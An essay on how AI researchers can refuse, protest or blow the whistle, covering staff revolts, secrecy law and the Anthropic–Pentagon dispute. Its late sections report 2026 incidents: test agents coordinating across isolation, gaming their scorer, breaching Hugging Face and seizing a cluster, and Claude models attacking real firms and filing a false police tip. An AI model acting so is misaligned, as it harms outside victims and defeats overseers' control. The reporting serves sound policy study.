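In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nearly 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, a number that later grew to about a thousand. This time management did not give way. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a former employee who had resigned over Maven. She thought layoffs had weakened the staff, and added that organizing was harder because Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018.

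Google's managers could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had accepted similar terms. This is the replacement argument applied to a company instead of a worker. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labeled it a supply chain risk and gave the military and its contractors six months to stop using its products. Anthropic challenged the label in court.

Dissent at OpenAI over its own Pentagon deal had a little more effect. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Altman apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The customers may have mattered as much as the staff did, and a project whose only customer is the state would not face a boycott.

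### The OpenAI revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's staff showed much greater power when the board dismissed Altman on Friday, 17 November 2023. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft (The Irish Times, *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, 2023). They wanted the board to resign and Altman to return. He was back five days after his dismissal (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*).

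Employers can usually replace people who quit, but this threat worked because too many staff made it at once. The board could have replaced one researcher or even fifty, but losing 97 percent of the staff would have left it with almost no company to run. Microsoft had also offered to hire the signers, so they could move together. Nobody at Los Alamos could have made a comparable threat, because no other employer was offering them work on the bomb.

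But the staff used this power to decide who led the company. Their demands concerned the board and Altman, and they did not ask OpenAI to change how it tested or released its systems. Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, later testified that the reasons included concerns about his honesty and his "resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). If she was right, the staff defeated the directors whose job was to restrain the company.

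Employees also had a financial reason to sign the open letter. They had been about to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that the dismissal put the sale in doubt. DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* (2023) relays accounts that few of the staff wanted to join Microsoft. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses remarks in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher who did not sign, recalled social pressure as well.

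Some signers took risks. Carter (2023) reported in *OpenAI staff are putting their visas at risk* that several held visas that depended on their jobs. Others may have thought that saving the company was the safer course. Sutskever had helped remove Altman, but he testified that he signed to keep OpenAI from being destroyed. If everyone had moved to Microsoft, they would have continued the same work without the board that had tried to check it.

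The revolt therefore shows that AI staff can coordinate within three days and overturn a decision made at the top, but not that they could do so for the sake of safety. Their demand protected the value of their shares, whereas a demand to stop training a dangerous system would put that value at risk. Competitors would also be unlikely to hire an entire staff to help them slow down.

### Rivals at home

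Scientists on the bomb project had one rival to worry about at a time. Los Alamos did later get a domestic competitor in the Livermore laboratory, but both worked for the same government, which could tell either of them to stop. An AI researcher can argue both that "if we don't, OpenAI will" and that "if America doesn't, China will". Coxon told Axios that he sometimes sensed "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help people justify pressing on.

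R2 is much weaker in the domestic version, because few Americans would consider another American company's success nearly as bad as China's. In the earlier example, with a 30 percent risk on each side, building is the better choice only if the chance that the rival builds is above about 29 percent. If the rival is another American company, whose success is worth 0.95 to us instead of 0.3, that threshold rises to about 85 percent.

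With several companies already competing, the chance that at least one of the others will build could easily be higher than that. But even if another company is certain to build, building beats abstaining by only 0.035 in this example, compared with 0.49 when the rival is foreign. If the researcher's own company had a 34 percent chance of losing control instead of 30, she would do better to let the other company go first. The domestic argument depends almost entirely on her company being at least as careful as its competitors. People at every company may believe this of their own, but unless the companies are all equally careful, some of them are wrong.

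Congress could also bind every American company by law, with courts and inspectors to enforce it, so that no company would have to trust another. No such remedy exists between countries. But a dissenter has to deal with both the rivalry between companies and the rivalry with China, because each can be used to argue against a solution to the other. If someone proposes a domestic law, an opponent can reply that China will pull ahead. If the American and Chinese governments reach an agreement, a company that doubts its enforcement can still say that its competitors will cheat.

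Merging the companies into one national project would eliminate competition between domestic laboratories. A project that worked through contracts would preserve it, and the government could use it in bargaining. In 2026, the Pentagon had much less need to meet Anthropic's conditions because other companies were willing to accept the Pentagon's.

### Leavers who found a competitor

Unhappy AI researchers can leave and start their own AI company, whereas a physicist at Los Alamos could not leave and start a bomb company. In 2021 a group led by Dario Amodei, who had co-led the team behind the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3, founded Anthropic after a dispute with OpenAI's executives, saying they wanted to put safety first. Sutskever later left OpenAI to found Safe Superintelligence, and David Silver left DeepMind after nearly 13 years and started a company that raised $1.1 billion in its first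 funding round.

Critics charge that Anthropic's founders sped up the race they were worried about. The founders added another well-funded competitor, drew safety-minded engineers into building stronger models, and sold those models to businesses and the military. Critics also dispute C1, the premise that someone will build the technology whatever we do. The journalist Karen Hao, who has written a history of OpenAI, argues that no other company would have spent so heavily on scaling up language models before ChatGPT proved that they could sell. If she is right, the founders helped make the premise true while they were still at OpenAI. But that criticism applies to their earlier work, which they could no longer undo by 2021.

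Anthropic replies with the careful-developer argument and adds that a leading company can study the most capable systems and set safety standards that others will feel pressure to match. There is some evidence that it has set such standards. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied its safety measures to the dangerous abilities of its models, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both published comparable policies by May 2024. Governments were pressing for such commitments at the time, so Anthropic cannot take all the credit, and a company may later weaken a policy it has published.

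Both the charge and the reply may be true, but the evidence for the charge is stronger. Anthropic has become the leading destination for researchers leaving DeepMind, and in 2025 it hired 22 research and engineering staff for every one it lost, according to Nolan. A competitor that strong very likely pushes the others to move faster. Its effect on their safety practices is harder to observe, and outsiders know little about what those companies would have done without it.

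This complicates Glover's hope that refusals might spread from one person to the next. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, their example did spread, but others could learn from it that a dissenter with enough talent and money can open another laboratory. In a national project that worked through contracts, the next group to leave could do the same, and the government might then become its customer.

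## What secrecy would take away from dissenters

AI researchers can speak publicly, compare notes and change employers because most of their work is commercial. A government that made this work secret could restrict all three freedoms, and it would probably start by deciding who may see the work.

### Clearance, compartments and leaving

Anyone who works with classified information needs a security clearance. American investigators look at an applicant's debts, drug use and foreign relatives, among other things, and only citizens qualify, with rare exceptions. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and left such decisions largely to the executive branch. An agency can therefore stop a critic from doing her job by withdrawing her clearance, and it is less likely to have to defend its reasons in court than a company that fires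 a critic.

Oppenheimer's career suggests that a state is more likely to use this power once it needs the person less. In 1943 army security officers objected to his communist friends and relatives, but Groves overruled them because he thought the project needed him. By 1954 the government needed him less, and the Atomic Energy Commission took away his clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the final ruling rested on his character and associations. The Energy Department vacated that ruling in 2022, 55 years after his death. A leading AI researcher with awkward opinions might likewise get into a national project easily, then find officials less tolerant once others could do the work.

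Managers of secret projects also divide the work into compartments, so that each person knows only what their job requires. In an AI project, the people who train a model might never see the results of tests for deception. Several teams could each notice odd behavior and treat it as a minor fault, because nobody had seen all the cases together. Compartments would also keep most staff from learning how far the rival had got, which they need to know to judge the argument about the rival. Rotblat could leave when he did only because he heard the news about Germany.

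Secrecy would also make a staff revolt much harder to organize. OpenAI's staff could revolt within days because they could talk to one another openly. People in separate compartments may not even know how many colleagues they have.

Dissenters would need official permission to publish, even after leaving the project. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for the review he had agreed to. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let it take his earnings from the book anyway. OpenAI gave up its restrictive exit agreements after bad publicity, but publicity will not end a secrecy agreement with the state, which usually lasts for life.

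Civilian staff in a national AI project could still resign, unlike many of the younger technicians at Los Alamos, who were drafted soldiers. But a researcher who resigned to found a competitor, as Anthropic's founders did, would have to use methods she had sworn to keep secret.

A project that worked through contracts might give security clearances to only a few hundred people in each company. Their colleagues could still protest, but they could no longer see the work they were protesting. Google's staff were already in roughly that position in 2026 when they objected to the use of Gemini on classified networks.

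### The people who would stay

A citizens-only rule would shut out most foreign staff, and the check on relatives could exclude even a naturalized American with family in China. Other people would refuse to apply, perhaps because they distrust the government of the day, dislike the idea of lifelong secrecy, or think a Chinese lead would not be so terrible.

This can change the balance of opinion in a project without changing anyone's mind. Suppose half of 1,000 researchers are foreign, and 60 percent of the foreigners and 30 percent of the citizens doubt that things would be much worse if the rival had the technology. The doubters are then 45 percent of the staff. Officials clear every citizen but only 100 of the foreigners, whose opinions are typical of the rest. Half of the remaining doubters then decline to join, along with a tenth of the others. That leaves 456 people, of whom 105, or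 23 percent, are doubters.

The numbers are invented, but a director who asked such a staff whether the race was necessary would find far more agreement than existed in the field, and might mistake it for expert consensus. A doubter inside the project would feel more alone than she had at her old company, and would have some reason to.

A secret project might keep its alignment researchers while losing its sceptics about China, because the careful-developer argument gives people who fear loss of control a reason to join. Those who stayed would also be harder to replace, since managers could no longer hire from anywhere in the world. Secrecy therefore weakens the replacement argument, although it also makes refusal and protest harder.

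### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

Whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report wrongdoing. A researcher who thinks a system might escape control may have a danger to report but no wrongdoing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was written partly to protect such people, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains. The main European protection is *Directive (EU) 2019/1937*, which has covered reports about breaches of the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. In the US Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a bill called the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025.

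| Rule | Who could report a danger that breaks no law | How serious it must be | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with authority over the matter |
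| EU directive | Staff, contractors and suppliers, but only if the conduct defeats the purpose of an EU rule | No fixed number | The employer, a public authority and, under conditions, the public |
| Federal bill (not law) | Current and former employees and independent contractors | "Substantial and specific" | The employer, regulators, law enforcement or Congress |

California's definition of a catastrophic risk explicitly includes a model that evades its developer's control. But a researcher would have to judge whether an unfamiliar danger could pass the 50-person threshold in a single incident. LawAI says that nobody knows how many employees count as responsible for such risks, and that the law excludes contractors, who do much of the safety testing. If no law has been broken, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, does not list the press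 among the permitted recipients of disclosures.

California's Labor Code section 1107 also excludes risk from "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk. A company training a model for a national project under a federal contract could argue that this exception covers the whole effort.

In the EU, ignoring a danger may break the law, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Their staff can report anonymously to the EU's AI Office through the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. But the AI Act and the EU's Whistleblower Directive would do little for someone in a secret project. The directive does not affect national rules on classified information, and the AI Act exempts systems built exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

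The American bill sets a lower bar than California does. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note that federal law has protected government employees who report substantial and specific dangers for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe. They argue for extending this protection to AI companies. However, the bill also requires that the company failed to respond appropriately to the danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that an employer could point to almost any response as a defense. They also note that the bill would not protect someone who went public, or prevent retaliation through a worker's visa.

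The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Grassley and a Democratic colleague had tried to add nearly identical protections to the annual defense bill, but Democrats blocked that bill in July over the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block must-pass defense policy bill over Iran war objections*. Protections could also come through the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft with its own section on AI whistleblowers. It would also override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), so staff in California might gain federal protection but lose state protection.

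### Secrecy law and official channels

None of these protections would permit a researcher to reveal classified information. The Congressional Research Service's *The Protection of Classified Information* (2023) summarizes several criminal laws against doing so. The best known, the Espionage Act of 1917, punishes anyone who has reason to believe that national defense information could injure the United States or help a foreign nation and willfully gives it to a person not entitled to it. The usual maximum is ten years in prison for each offense. Passing secrets to a foreign government can bring a life sentence or, in some cases, the death penalty.

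The Act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Daniel Ellsberg, who gave newspapers a secret history of the Vietnam War in 1971, tried to tell the jury why he had copied it, but the judge stopped him. The judge later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, so the jury never decided whether Ellsberg was guilty. Under this law, it would make little difference whether an AI researcher who wanted to warn the public had found a danger or a crime.

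The Atomic Energy Act treats all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons as "restricted data" unless the government has declassified it, so a physicist's idea can be secret from the moment she has it, even if she has never worked for the state. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing a hydrogen bomb article that its writer had assembled from open sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after others published similar material.

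Congress has passed no such law for AI. If it did, researchers outside the project could break the law by discussing their own work, and the project's critics would lose the independent experts who might support them. A warning that a system was hard to control might fall outside the definition if it left out technical detail, but it would be hard to persuade anyone without that detail. Such a law would also be harder to apply than the original, since companies and universities worldwide already use most of the methods.

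On paper, a cleared researcher at an intelligence agency is better placed to report a danger than most people at a private company. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2021) says that intelligence whistleblowers include employees and contractors who report a substantial danger to public health and safety. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *WHAT ARE MY IC PROTECTIONS?* says that whistleblower protections extend to reprisals against someone's clearance, and that inspectors general, the agencies' internal watchdogs, enforce them.

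To reach Congress, though, the researcher would normally have to raise an "urgent concern". The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Making Lawful Disclosures* says this includes a serious or flagrant problem in an intelligence activity but excludes differences of opinion about public policy. If she and the director disagreed about how likely the next system was to escape control, an inspector general could honestly call that either a serious problem or a policy disagreement about how much risk the country should accept.

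In 2019, the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although the intelligence community's inspector general considered it urgent. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. Congress has since given inspectors general sole authority to decide what counts as urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, but legal authority does little to protect an official whom the president can remove.

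These rules cover intelligence agencies, but an AI project might belong to the Energy or Defense Department. Gitau and colleagues describe a separate law that protects employees of federal contractors who report wrongdoing, including a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A commercial researcher could gain some protection when her company took a government contract. In 2026, a House subcommittee proposed a system for reporting AI incidents inside the Defense Department. The proposal includes protected disclosures but few details, according to *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026).

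### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The closest real test of state pressure on a commercial AI laboratory did not involve a secret project. Anthropic's contract terms barred the use of its Claude models for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance, and in February 2026 the company refused to relax those terms. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the government direct private production. Instead he labeled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Claude. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, as Fortune's *Judge* (2026) recounts.

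Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, that asked their own managers to refuse the same uses. They argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that another would give in. This attempt to solve a trust dilemma among companies failed, because both Google and OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's terms in some form. More than 30 employees of the two companies later filed a brief in support of Anthropic's lawsuit.

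Anthropic brought two cases under different laws and got opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had acted illegally because it wanted to "make a public example out of Anthropic". She found no real basis for thinking the company would sabotage its model. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) quotes her term "unlawful retaliation". According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the Pentagon could still stop buying Claude, but it could not tell its contractors to cut unrelated ties with the company.

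A month later, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under a 2018 law on supply chain security. The majority thought the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They left it to the president and the defense secretary to balance the risks (Stanciuc 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

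The dispute partly supports the claim that commercial laboratories are freer. Anthropic refused a powerful customer, argued in public, sued and won one of its cases. Its staff did not face prison, and employees of its competitors could openly take its side. But the government quickly found other suppliers, and under the appeals court's reasoning, it could treat a company's safety restrictions as a security risk.

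In a secret project, Anthropic's managers could not have told the public what the government wanted. They might not have been able to tell a court either, because the government can withhold evidence that it says would reveal state secrets. The dispute was about how the military could use a finished product, and no government has yet punished an American laboratory for refusing to train a system that the laboratory feared it could not control.

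### Calls for nationalization

People who want the state to take over AI companies disagree about why. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* predicted a government AI project by 2027 or 2028 and argued that no startup could be trusted with superintelligence in a contest with China. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman says the government should use the Defense Production Act to take the technology from its owners without paying them. That would be difficult, because the Act's powers to seize property lapsed in 1953 and the Constitution requires compensation.

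Nationalization could make some kinds of dissent easier, partly because it would remove company shares and domestic competition. A single director could order a pause without losing customers. Congress would also have a clearer claim to know what the project was doing.

The main argument against a national AI project is that researchers would face one employer with the power to classify their objections. Katzke and Futerman add that a state racing for superintelligence would have to work quickly and in secret, and therefore without public input. They also think the state probably couldn't hide a project of the necessary size from a rival, which might attack it to protect its own nuclear deterrent. If they are right, secrecy could leave American citizens knowing less about the project than foreign intelligence services do.

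This objection is stronger against Aschenbrenner's project than against Ackerman's. A state can own a laboratory without hiding what it does, and someone who wants public control has reason to insist on open hearings and published safety tests. It is uncertain whether any government would allow that openness during a race.

### Dissent in only one country

A supporter of secrecy may say that if American researchers can refuse, protest and leak while Chinese researchers cannot, dissent slows only the American project. Anyone who weakens that project would then be helping China, which silences its critics.

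There is good evidence that Chinese researchers are less free. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The next month The Information reported that some employees of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek had been made to hand over their passports. China's law on state secrets, revised in 2024, requires people with access to secrets to get permission to travel abroad and restricts them for a period after they leave their posts. China also has no free press that a dissenter could take her story to.

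Some prominent Chinese scientists warn about AI. In March 2024, the computer scientist Andrew Yao and several colleagues joined Western researchers in Beijing to call for limits on dangerous systems. Calling for limits is much milder than accusing their own government of recklessness, so it is little evidence of what a researcher inside a secret Chinese project could do. The Soviet bomb program produced one great dissenter, Sakharov, but his dissent did not stop the Soviet arms build-up. He published an essay abroad on nuclear war and intellectual freedom in 1968, and officials barred him from secret work.

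So the objection has force against refusing to work, at least for someone who is sure that the rival will build the system and that the rival's success would be much worse. It has less force against a warning about safety. An internal warning that leads engineers to find a fault makes the country's own system less dangerous, even if it delays the work. A closed state may lose that benefit, because a government that punishes people for bad news is likely to learn of its own dangers late. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new respiratory illness, which turned out to be Covid-19.

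Slowing down also hurts the United States less if its rival depends partly on copying American work. If only American insiders were likely to report a breach of an agreement, an American negotiator could reasonably ask for more inspections in China to compensate.

### An engineer and a broken treaty

Suppose the United States and China have agreed not to train AI systems above a certain size, and an American engineer discovers that her government is secretly training one. As far as she knows, China is keeping its word. She has gone to the inspector general, who told her it was a policy matter. She now has to decide whether to expose the breach.

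If she had found an illegal stockpile of ordinary weapons, the argument for silence would be that her country gained from cheating and would suffer if caught. Own-side risk weakens that argument. In the earlier example with a 30 percent risk on each side, building the system ourselves was worth 0.7 and mutual restraint was worth 0.9. If exposure doesn't restore the treaty, assume it starts an open race that each side is equally likely to win. The race is worth about 0.46, the average of 0.7 if we win and 0.21 if China wins. Exposure is then better than silence if it has more than about a 55 percent chance of restoring the treaty. Without own-side risk, the secret project would be worth 1, and exposure could never be worth more.

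That assumes the secret would last if the engineer stayed silent. If there is a 50 percent chance that China finds out anyway and starts to race, silence is worth only about 0.58, and exposure needs a 28 percent chance of success. If her own side posed no risk, exposure would need a 70 percent chance. The engineer cannot know any of these numbers, and someone who has already risked her career by objecting may overestimate what a disclosure would achieve.

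From her commercial work, she knows what safety tests a normal laboratory would have run, and former colleagues can vouch for her competence without knowing any secrets. She may also have savings from her old shares. None of that protects her from prosecution, and a job offer from another company would be of little use if she were imprisoned. Critics may also suggest that she wants to help her former employer or protect the value of its shares. She cannot assume that somebody else will speak up, because in a project divided into compartments she may be the only person who both knows about the breach and understands it.

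The system's autonomy mainly affects how long she can wait. A warhead in a bunker would give her time to try Congress, then another committee, then perhaps a new administration. If the system could do harm during training, it might be too late by the time anyone answered her. Even the EU directive, which is fairly strict about delays, allows employers three months to tell a whistleblower what they have done in response, and a training run can finish in that time. But urgency also makes mistakes more likely, and if she has misread a test result, she could wreck a treaty needlessly.

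Exposure could reassure China or provoke it, depending partly on whom the dissenter tells. A congressional committee with the right clearances might stop the project before Beijing learned of it. If she told the press, China would have proof that the United States had cheated and would wonder what else it was hiding. But if the US government then shut the project down and admitted inspectors, China would also see that such a breach was hard to conceal. Giving the evidence directly to Chinese officials would carry the heaviest penalty and look most like spying. In each case, she could report the existence and size of the training run without revealing how to build the system.

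When Pasechnik revealed that the Soviet Union was violating the ban on biological weapons, the British and American governments did not restart their own programs. They pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and in 1992 Russia agreed to mutual visits, though the arrangement later broke down. But Pasechnik had fled to the rival side, and the West had already given up biological weapons because it thought it could do without them. A government that believes superintelligence will decide who dominates the world may not show the same restraint.

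Vil Mirzayanov, a Russian chemist, was still living in Russia when he and a colleague revealed in a Moscow newspaper in September 1992 that the country had secretly developed a new kind of nerve agent. Russia signed the treaty banning chemical weapons soon afterwards. The authorities arrested Mirzayanov but dropped the case in 1994. His disclosure did not start an arms race or stop the treaty, and for years other governments did little about it. They added the agents, known as Novichok, to the treaty's list of controlled chemicals only in 2019, the year after attackers used one in an attempted murder in England.

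## A product that may act on its own

An AI system can pick a target if its developers let it work unsupervised. This was not true of the nerve agents that Mirzayanov revealed, though they could leak from their containers. The difference affects both the case for building such a system and the position of anyone who objects.

Autonomy and misalignment are different properties. A system is autonomous, in the sense used here, if it acts without a human instruction for each step. In 1943 the German and American navies began using torpedoes that steered toward the sound of a ship's propellers. No sailor guided them after launch, but they did what their makers wanted. An AI agent, which uses software tools over many steps to finish a task, is also autonomous, even if it does exactly what its developers hoped. A chatbot that flatters people because flattery earned high ratings in training is slightly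 misaligned but hardly autonomous, since it only answers when someone writes to it.

A dissenter might worry about autonomy because a misaligned agent can do harm that nobody ordered, and even an obedient one can do work that human employees might have refused to do.

### Whether anyone would possess it

The rival argument's premise R2, that it would be worse for the rival to have the technology than for us to have it, assumes that whoever builds an AI system will control it. A country that has a bomb can decide whether to use it or leave it in storage. A country whose AI system ignores instructions can't make that decision, even though it has the computers the system runs on.

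The earlier inequality shows that the rival argument weakens as the risk of losing control rises. If the rival is certain to build, raising that risk from 30 to 90 percent on each side cuts the advantage of building from 0.49 to 0.07. If neither side could control its system, the advantage would be zero, and any chance that the rival would abstain would make abstaining better.

A threat deters a rival only if the rival expects peace in return for holding back, and a government cannot promise that if its AI system may attack unprompted. This weakens the case for building such a system to deter a war, as Rotblat hoped to do with the bomb. A supporter of building could reply that control comes in degrees, and that a system that followed nearly every order would still be a great military advantage. That may be true if the purpose is to win a war.

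The rival may also be unable to tell whether anyone ordered an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. If the victim had been a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing might have spent those four days wondering whether the US government had ordered the attack, and they might not have believed OpenAI's explanation.

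### Objecting before there is a finished product

The scientists who protested in 1945 could object to the decision to drop the bomb. Nobody made a comparable decision before the attack on Hugging Face. An internal model that OpenAI never meant to release was behind most of the attack, so a researcher waiting to object to its release would never have had the chance.

There were earlier signs of trouble. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software system, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In late May an internal team noticed an agent taking part in this messaging and gaining forbidden access to the internet. The agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July and security staff investigated, but the leaders in charge of the response did not know how much the agents were communicating. The company repaired the system and resumed its tests,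 and within days the agents were attacking Hugging Face.

So an objection would have had to come between late May and early July, from the few people who had seen the messages. They would have had to ask colleagues to stop expensive work over what probably looked like an oddity. Such an objection would be even harder to make in a secret project, where information is compartmentalized. Since the attack, OpenAI has promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Staff who receive one of the most severe alerts should now pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule makes objecting part of someone's job, which may prevent more harm than a petition would.

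Early objections also rest on weaker evidence. Most strange behavior in training is harmless, and a director who has heard several false alarms may ignore a real one.

Better isolation might restore the gap between making a system and using it. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos called the attack "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and argued that long-established security fundamentals still decide the outcome. If he is right, a state laboratory with no outside connections could train and test a system safely, and dissenters could again wait to protest until the decision to use it. But OpenAI had also tested its isolated environment and thought it was sound. And a government that wants a system to defend networks or run operations will eventually have to connect it to something.

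### The attack on Hugging Face

The AI incidents of 2026 gave researchers a warning that their systems might act on their own. The scientists at Los Alamos had no such warning about the bomb, which could not choose its own target. Observers disagree about what the 2026 incidents mean.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a hacking test. Each agent had to exploit a particular flaw in a program and retrieve a secret string of text as proof. Many of the tasks were impossible. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93 percent of the tasks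 the agents discussed with each other were among those 198.

About 1,200 agents that should have been working alone found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. They divided up the work, and some ran experiments that could ruin their own chances but might help the others. Hundreds worked on ways to deceive the automated scorer. When some found a way into Hugging Face, about 700 joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. In 97 cases, the reasoning showed an interest in learning about the scorer or getting access to it.

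The attack was pointless even by the agents' own standard. Most of them already had the right answer by cheating. In their reasoning, they assumed that the scorer would check how they had obtained it, but OpenAI's version of the test did not.

Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task or unethical, but nearly all of those continued with it. One gave its reasons as "task impossible, peers doing it", which is close to the replacement argument. A few declined to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that alerted one.

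The harm was small for an attack of this size. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that the agents reached five customer datasets, internal credentials and one database. Hugging Face found no unauthorized software changes that had reached users. The agents also gained control of one of OpenAI's research clusters, though the company says this did not affect customer data. OpenAI began shutting down the remaining test runs on 19 July, after noticing them, so this was not a complete loss of control.

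The main dispute is whether the fault lay in the agents or in their surroundings. OpenAI blames both and calls the attack a "warning shot". It ran the tests without the protections it uses for customers. When it later added the instructions and controls from ChatGPT, the agents' tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that safeguards work, but it also means that the model's good behavior depended heavily on them. A national project would have to run similar tests without safeguards to learn what its systems could do.

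Observers also disagree about what the attack implies for more capable systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) uses the attack to argue for pacing. He grants that the economic damage was minimal, but worries that a similarly misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. His forecast is a guess about capabilities that no agent had yet shown. He also runs a competitor of OpenAI, although he says every company should act as if the attack had happened to it.

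The investigation was only partly independent. OpenAI did not pay for it, but OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered and could remove non-public information. The terms excluded the warning signs in training and the agents' attack on OpenAI itself after 13 July. They also excluded whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, which a dissenter would most want to know. Hugging Face's chief executive asked for more openness, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*, which also cites Reuters sources who said that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was contained.

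### Anthropic's disclosures

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organizations during those runs. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

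In the most serious case for the victim, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public repository, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in about an hour. An internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

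On 30 July Anthropic said these incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had thought they were in a simulation. In September it changed its mind and reported two kinds of misalignment. The models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and they pursued the task recklessly. When investigators edited the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal model may have stopped by luck, since it usually continued when investigators reran it from earlier points. The investigators still found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to avoid oversight.

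A researcher who said in early August that the incidents showed misalignment would have contradicted her employer's published view. Within weeks, her employer would have agreed with her. The same records supported both readings, and it took experiments to choose between them.

Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

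On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on random web pages when it sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) says police criticized Anthropic for taking two months to report the incident.

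Dissenters can cite these incidents, which are more persuasive than a theoretical argument, only because the companies published them. If OpenAI had kept its tests secret, Anthropic might not have searched its own records, and the public would not have heard about either company's incidents. If a state classified such incidents, its researchers would be in the same position as the physicists, who could warn about a danger but had no public example to cite.

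### When AI does the research

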